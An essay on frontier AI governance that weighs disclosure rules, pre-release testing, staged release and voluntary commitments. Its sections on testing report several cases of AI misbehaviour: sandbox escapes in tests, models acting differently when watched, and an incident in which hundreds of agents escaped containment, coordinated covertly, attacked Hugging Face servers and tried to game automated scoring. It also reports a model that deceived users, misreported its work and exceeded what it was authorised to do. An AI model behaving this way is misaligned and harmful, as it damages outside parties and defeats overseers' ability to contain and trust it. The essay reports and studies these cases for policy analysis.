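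Their main argument is separate from the history and rests on a distinction between "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, and "process" rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information. They list 15 goals for process rules, which the table groups by what each would provide.

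| What it would provide | Goals |
| --- | --- |
| A public body able to study AI | National AI governance institutes |
| Basic facts about models | Registration, descriptions of intended uses, records of computing power |
| Judgements of risk | Internal assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks to society |
| Details of safeguards | Security measures, shutdown procedures |
| Information from use | Monitoring reports, incident reports, labels on AI-generated content |
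| Ways to check the documents | Access for the public and officials, comparison in court, protection for whistleblowers |

Comparison in court is the least familiar of the 15 policy goals that Casper and colleagues list. A judge could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would put a company that had looked less carefully for risks at a disadvantage. At present, a company can be better off writing nothing down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may help the other side in a lawsuit. They compared governments in February 2025 and found that the EU fully met nine of the goals and the United States met one. American state laws have since met several more.

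The argument supports only measures much weaker than a release licence. A licence is a substantive rule, and Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty may justify postponing substantive rules. They also respond to the objection that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They say that if this happens, it will be because people found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about what it consumes.

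The best objection comes from Amodei's experience with Anthropic's safety policy. He writes that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the likely result was that items of little importance took up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A statute is harder to revise than a company policy. Process rules can cause the same problem, since a badly designed reporting duty can keep a safety team busy with the wrong tests.

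Casper and colleagues can reply that their goals are less likely to go out of date because they are not tied to any particular risk. But a developer can satisfy a general duty to "assess risks" with an assessment from which nobody learns anything, so a competent regulator has to keep updating what the reports must contain.

### Policies for learning

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill on frontier AI, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same month he asked three experts to prepare what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which first set out "trust but verify" for frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argued that evidence includes predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has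 already happened.

Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised for demanding a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. The two positions are closer than the criticism suggests. Both allow a government to ask companies for information when evidence is weak, but expect stronger evidence before it restricts what they can do.

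Under a "trust but verify" approach, the state lets developers design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise and information, and officials would probably design worse ones. It then requires developers to publish what they do and gives others ways to check it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for outside testers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. They drew partly on experience with consumer products and energy, where regulators benefited from an industry's knowledge as long as someone independent could verify its claims. They also saw a reason not to wait in the history of the internet, where early design choices shaped the system for decades.

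SB 53 put part of this into law through its disclosure and reporting duties. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, since it is meant to generate evidence for later policy. They say it should not be the last step. But under SB 53, no test result or number of incidents automatically leads to stricter rules, so the legislature has to notice the evidence, agree on what it means and pass another law while the models keep improving.

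*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, tries to shorten that interval. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some regulation. They also assume that nobody yet knows the best form of regulation and that governments take a long time to build the capacity for it. If these assumptions are right, governments should prepare now to regulate later. They would need:

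- the power to collect information from developers, and secure channels for whistleblowers;
- legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute;
- staff and methods for testing models before release;
- arrangements for sharing information with allies;
- voluntary security standards to keep model weights from being stolen.

Winter and Bullock say this would impose negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They think the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Leaving matters to the market fails because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety.

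In the two-period example, preparation gives a government a better chance of learning the truth during a delay, and perhaps of recalling a dangerous model in time. Preparation is therefore valuable whatever the odds, but it doesn't settle whether to hold the model back in the meantime. If the loss is 150 and irreversible, a government that builds an excellent testing agency but allows the release anyway still suffers the loss. Supporters of approval and of light-touch rules could both accept most of the list and still disagree about whether to allow release by default while officials are learning.

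### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's policy is a useful test of waiting because the company said in advance what it was waiting for. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day act dangerously by itself or help someone make biological weapons. The company didn't know exactly what form the risks would take, or how to test for or reduce them. It therefore supported disclosure first, expecting later evidence to show where binding rules were needed. In 2025 it backed the California and New York laws.

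The evidence came on 7 April 2026, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was strikingly good at computer security tasks. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into working attack tools and combine those tools into a complete attack.

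Outside testers broadly agreed but found limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The institute also found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

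In June, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time to go beyond transparency. Anthropic published its proposal for mandatory testing and a power to block releases. In November, Amodei extended the idea to training and internal use.

Part of this evidence supports waiting. A rule written in 2024 might have required the wrong tests, because researchers had not yet learned which danger would appear first or what it would look like in practice. They learned this in the laboratory, before any general release.

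Waiting revealed much less about which dangers to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues had already named biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in 2023, and these are three of the four risks in Anthropic's 2026 proposal. The speed of the change was also visible, because the British institute had been tracking AI's hacking ability since 2023. A government could have spent those years training evaluators and giving an agency the power to update its tests, without first deciding what the tests would contain. Winter and Bullock recommend something close to this.

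The delay also meant that the public depended on one company's judgement. No American law in April would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone. It chose to restrict the release to what The Decoder put at about 50 companies. This was better than holding the model back entirely, because those companies could repair important software in the meantime. In the two-period example, if trusted users safely gained 2 from the model in the first period, holding it back from everyone else would be better than a general release whenever the chance of learning the truth was above one in nine. But another developer might have chosen differently, and The Decoder expected comparable models to follow soon.

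More evidence arrived before any binding rules did. Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in July. The Hugging Face incident happened the same month. In June, Amodei had worried that even governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. If Congress had passed his proposal on the day Anthropic published it, developers would have had until December, eight months after Mythos Preview appeared, to engage an independent evaluator.

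It also matters who decides that the evidence is sufficient. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf also questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic supported disclosure while it considered the risks unclear, and supported binding rules after its own model had made them clear. Both positions may have been sincere, but a government with its own testers wouldn't have needed to wait for a developer to change its mind.

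Cyberattacks were also a relatively favourable case for waiting, because defenders could use the same model to find and fix the flaws. Amodei thinks that biological risks may come soon and that severe ones may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A company can release a software patch within days of finding a flaw, but a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

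## Whether tests before release can show that a model is safe

Approval and delay both depend on good tests. So far, developers and outside evaluators have been much better at finding dangers in frontier models than at ruling them out.

### What the tests measure

| Method | What evaluators learn | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability evaluation | Whether the model can do a dangerous task | Whether they drew out its full ability |
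| Propensity test | How often the model misbehaves when it has the chance | Whether it behaves the same way elsewhere |
| Adversarial testing | Whether skilled people can make the model misbehave | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Safeguard test | How many harmful requests get through, and how many harmless ones don't | New ways round the safeguard, or theft of the model |
| Safety case | Whether all the evidence together supports a claim of safety | False assumptions and missing dangers |

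Capability scores are the easiest test results to compare. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The score shows that the model is good at finding bugs, but not whether it would break into a computer without instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a system can do and when it would try.

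Anthropic tested whether its models would escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and put the models in more than 1,800 situations, in most of which the only way to solve the task was to escape. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the situations, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, released in June. This looks like a big improvement, but models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave differently.

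Safeguards need their own tests, because a developer may release a dangerous model behind filters. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is Mythos 5.2 with stricter filters that pass risky questions about biology and hacking to a weaker model. A developer can learn from ordinary use how often the filters block harmless requests, but it needs testers as inventive as real attackers to learn how often harmful requests get through. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard on Fable 5 soon after its launch.

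A safety case combines such results into a written argument. Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public in April, is close to one. The company argued that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. It also disclosed that the model had sometimes been willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks. The claim about deception will be harder to defend as models improve. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic mainly described what had changed since the previous assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a company can dismiss small changes one at a time until the original argument no longer holds.

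Even a convincing test result does not by itself show that a model is "safe enough". If a model does badly on a virology test, a regulator who relies on that result has to assume that the testers got the best out of the model, that the test resembles the work an attacker would need help with, and that nobody will later make the model more useful by connecting it to better tools. If the model did well but has safeguards, the regulator has to assume that they will hold. Even if these assumptions are correct, some risk will remain, and no evaluator can settle whether the public should accept it.

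### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

If a model writes even one working cyberattack in a test, it has the ability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it lacks it. The task may have been beyond the model, or the testers may have worded the request badly, given the model too little time or left out a tool that a criminal would have.

A model that passes a safety test may still be dangerous, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Out of 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones would pass, so a model that passed would still have a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous. A second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated errors would cut this to about 0.4 percent, but one that missed the same models as the first would not reduce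 it at all. In practice, evaluators would also have to guess the 80 percent figure, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous.

Rare failures cause a similar problem. If testers attack a safeguard 3,000 times and never get through, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one such attack in 1,000 would work. Hundreds of attacks in a million could still succeed, and criminals may use methods the testers never considered.

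### Tests and real use

Good benchmark results don't reliably predict what happens when people use a model. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". A model can sometimes reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test through a shortcut, which inflates its score.

The format of a test also affects the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that the size of the gap was hard to predict. If a regulator set a pass mark of 90 percent, a model that scored 95 in one format and 80 in another would pass or fail depending on the format chosen. The paper recommends testing models in the full range of set-ups in which companies intend to use them.

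The best evidence on the gap in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Models had been outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, and the researchers tested whether the models would help beginners in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

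Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the difference means almost nothing. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, though that difference could have been chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

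The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests overstated what models could do for beginners in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the models were safe. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but at the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since a more skilled user or a model with better tools might do more.

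Trials like this also take a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while this one was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A regulator who wanted evidence of this quality for every model would have to delay each release for most of a year or rely on results from earlier models.

### Thresholds without a failing mark

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which assesses the same decision for Mythos 5.1, explains that the threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic had teams use the model on substitute research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria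 and another on rare earths.

The results were mixed. On the virus problem, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were.

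Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He writes in thezvi that he expects a sudden jump in ability from some future model and is not convinced that this method would catch it in advance. The objection is serious even for someone who accepts the November judgement. If a company hasn't said beforehand what would count as failing, it can decide after seeing the results. Anthropic could fairly answer that experts notice things a single score leaves out, but a regulator would find it hard to apply such a judgement equally to every company.

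Biological risks may be especially hard to test for. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological abilities are harder to observe and measure than hacking abilities, where the warning signs were relatively clear. One response is to act before a model reaches the final threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic already adds protections below the CB-2 threshold, and proposes warning levels based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon.

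A numerical threshold reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. Anthropic has another threshold for AI that doubles the speed of its research progress. For an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, METR's central estimate was a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 itself fell short, then acknowledged in a securities filing the day after its release that the company had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. With a range like METR's, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, because a developer couldn't show that the speed-up was below two and a regulator couldn't show that it was above.

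### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test of dangerous abilities caused damage outside the laboratory. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The company had turned off some safeguards because refusals would have hidden how well the models could hack. The models worked as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

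Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, in an internal system that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw agents doing so and using the package system as a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package system. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

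The next day, the agents found another way to communicate and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but could not identify the model. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, found the connection to the attack on 20 July and announced it the following day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

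The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI (2026) had first said the models were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked in order to fool it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the account, but Wijk and colleagues say the undisclosed redactions weren't important to their conclusions.

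ExploitGym measures skill, so its scores would not have shown that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack an outside company. Investigators learned this by reading the agents' messages and reasoning. A regulator who received only a summary of test results could easily miss the most important thing that happened during a test.

### Danger before release

A licence for public release would not have covered the research model. It might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the incident lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Officials could therefore have been right to approve the commercial product and still not have prevented the attack. Axios reported similar cases at Anthropic and Meta, which have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

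Companies use unreleased models for more than testing. According to Anthropic's assessment, the company used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and producing data while the public had no access to it. A flaw in such a model could affect the company's security or the next model long before an official saw a release application. Kwon and Casper described this gap in general terms, and the Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of it so far.

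Closing the gap would require rules that apply earlier. Developers might have to meet standards for isolating models during dangerous tests, monitor the models, and report serious warning signs even when nobody outside the company has been harmed. If OpenAI had reported the activity its staff saw in late May, an outside expert would have had about six weeks to ask for stronger isolation. Without such standards, an approval law could increase the danger by requiring more tests with the safeguards off.

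### What follows from weak tests

People who favour light-touch rules can reasonably conclude that governments shouldn't make release depend on tests this poor. Officials would hold back some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, and the public might trust an official certificate more than it deserved. People who favour precaution can conclude from the same evidence that the developer should wait, because the developer is proposing to expose other people to the risk.

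The second conclusion, "wait until the tests are good enough", could mean waiting forever unless somebody defines good enough. In biology, a regulator could ask someone to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues before a release, with more people, more training and newer models. Nobody has a comparable procedure for a model that might be hiding its intentions, so a fixed delay would be harder to justify there as a way of learning.

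The first conclusion goes too far in a different way, because tests too poor to certify a model can still give good reason to stop one. If a model produces a working attack on a hospital's software, that is strong evidence of danger, however incomplete the rest of the testing was. A law could therefore let officials block a release when evaluators, including the independent ones that several proposals would require, find a severe danger that the safeguards don't control, without treating every other model as proven safe. Unclear cases would remain, and a one-time yes-or-no decision is a crude way to handle them.

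### Approval once, or release in stages

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it didn't know what effect machine-written text might have. Mowshowitz recalls in *Claude Mythos* (thezvi) that the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview was much more specific, since it had seen the model find serious flaws in widely used software.

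Anthropic then widened access in steps. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone, with strict filters that it expected to act in under 5 percent of sessions. The less restricted version went first to a small group of people defending important systems, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In August the company changed the biology filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted questions by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. By November, organisations doing useful work in security or biomedicine could apply for the less restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

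A single decision before release couldn't have used what the company learned along the way. For example, when Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face instead used a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted defenders.

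The early stages of a staged release are better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If 1,000 people use a model for 30 days, they produce 30,000 days of use. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 days of use would have about a 95 percent chance of appearing. A fault that occurs once in 10 million days would have only a 0.3 percent chance, but would soon occur if 100 million people used the model. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last stage, and someone has to be able to restrict access again.

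| | One approval before release | Staged release with monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Tests up to the date of the decision | Tests, then experience from each group of users |
| If a problem appears later | The authority needs a separate power to intervene | The developer or authority can return to an earlier stage |
| If one early user could cause a disaster | The authority can refuse | Good checks on users are essential |
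| If anyone can download the model | The authority must decide before release | Later stages can't be reversed |

The two can be combined, with an authority approving each increase in access, much as a drug moves through larger and larger trials. At present the company, under pressure from its rivals, decides when a model moves to the next stage. The authority could ask the company to state in advance what would justify wider access and what would end it. The stages would need to start with the developer's own staff and computers, since the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never had users outside the company.

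## Whether disclosure, voluntary commitments and lawsuits restrain developers

Voluntary commitments, disclosure requirements and the risk of losing lawsuits can restrain a company even when it alone decides whether to release a model. Light-touch regulation depends on these restraints. There is now a fair amount of evidence about voluntary commitments, but much less about disclosure laws, which are new, or about AI lawsuits, most of which concern harm to individuals.

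### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. Congress has still passed no such rules more than three years after the first companies signed.

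Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

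A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. High scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the commitments.

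The study's clearest finding is that the White House created no way to monitor the commitments. More than two years later, the public still couldn't tell which companies had kept them, so a company had very little to lose by breaking them.

### Promises that weaken

Later assessments have looked at companies' safety frameworks and conduct more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) evaluated nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

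| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The tough grades aren't surprising, because they depend on the experts' judgement and the institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Mistral, which lets users download its models, objected that the method didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek hadn't answered the survey. Over six months, one company improved and four got worse. This trend is more informative than any single grade, because 35 of the 37 indicators didn't change.

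*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of 12 developers, suggests that public scoring may lead companies to improve, since a reputation for safety affects hiring and relations with regulators. It cites research on other public evaluations to support this. Meta's small improvement fits this idea, but xAI's fall doesn't.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This removes much of the pledge's value, because it lets a company carry on when a rival is about to overtake it, which is when it is most tempted to do so. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggested that the voluntary system had begun to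 erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

In an earlier case, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to defining its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy no longer contained that commitment. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* replied that the original pledge had also covered tests for early warning signs, which were still missing. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy that it published, but hadn't mentioned it in its main list of revisions.

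*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common this is. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it.

- The account failed to identify 64 percent of the changes clearly. For 30 percent, it gave no hint at all.
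- Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them.
- Companies failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of it row by row, and no other person coded the changes independently. The counts also give trivial and vital promises equal weight. Still, the study suggests a simple remedy, requiring companies to list every change. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu checked one of these in full and found that it showed all five important changes.

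### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should:

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems;
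2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them too;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's outside audit goes further than California's law, which requires none, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Under the accord, Congress or an agency might eventually turn the measures into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

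The libertarian Cato Institute broadly welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) liked its flexibility, its use of outside auditors and the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce it, but thought it left the government's role undefined. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never gets one. A voluntary promise could therefore have some legal force.

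FTC enforcement would work best for promises that are easy to check. The FTC could find out whether a company had hired an auditor, but it would struggle to prove that a company's monitoring was too weak to count as a control. The accord doesn't seem to oblige anyone to publish what the auditors find, so it could repeat the main weakness of the 2023 commitments. The government's own arrangements are no easier to check. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August the White House agreed with the leading companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but didn't make it public.

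Competition law limits how much companies can promise one another. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors can coordinate on safety. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because they could help established companies keep out new ones. If companies can't lawfully agree to slow down together, any company that keeps a promise to slow down may fall behind its competitors.

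### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute depends entirely on developers giving it access voluntarily. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, although similar American organisations had access. The British government said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

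It isn't clear who made the decision. The institute wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). LBC attributes the decision to a request from the White House (*White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). There is better evidence of such a request for the next models, which OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026) cites a *Politico* report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies not to share the models with Britain until American officials had tested them (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

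If the White House was also responsible for the Mythos 5.1 decision, the case is weak evidence of Anthropic's willingness or unwillingness to keep its promises. It still shows that voluntary testing can stop whenever the company or its government chooses. Britain had no legal right to the model and had to lobby Washington, which changed its policy in October. The institute then began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident access would continue but said a country relying on "someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

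The institute could get a legal right to test models. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights recommended establishing the institute in law, and OpenAI suggested that it play a central role in new British rules. Parliament could then make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't force an American company to hand over a model offered only to American customers, as Mythos 5.1 apparently was at the time.

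### Two companies that held back

Companies have also shown restraint when no law required it. On 28 September, the day before the Joint Commitment, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but in tests it was more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

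This is evidence that internal tests can stop a release, even shortly before a company's developer conference. But the faults were also commercial, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work, so OpenAI's interests and the public's largely coincided. The harder case would be a model that customers love and that is dangerous only to other people. OpenAI also shelved only the release; according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it planned to keep refining the underlying model. Separately, OpenAI paused training and testing its most capable models with tools after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions.

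Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a matter of ordinary product quality. The company postponed its next main training run by at least six weeks and said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one. Smaller research projects continued.

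Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* pointed out that Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, also has to manage investors' expectations. Better security also has commercial benefits, since Anthropic would lose a great deal if someone stole its model weights.

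Amodei promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. That will be a more demanding test, because Anthropic hasn't said publicly what progress would be enough and will judge that itself. Neither company's decision bound its competitors. Amodei seems to agree that such decisions aren't enough, since his essay announcing the delay also asked for regulators who could block training and releases.

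### SB 53 after its first year

SB 53 has prompted developers to publish safety documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published new or fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a model.

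Zhu argues that the law imposes the wrong duty by requiring companies to justify a revised framework, since a company can give general reasons without listing what it changed. The framework Anthropic wrote for the new laws went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic publishes an itemised list of the changes but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

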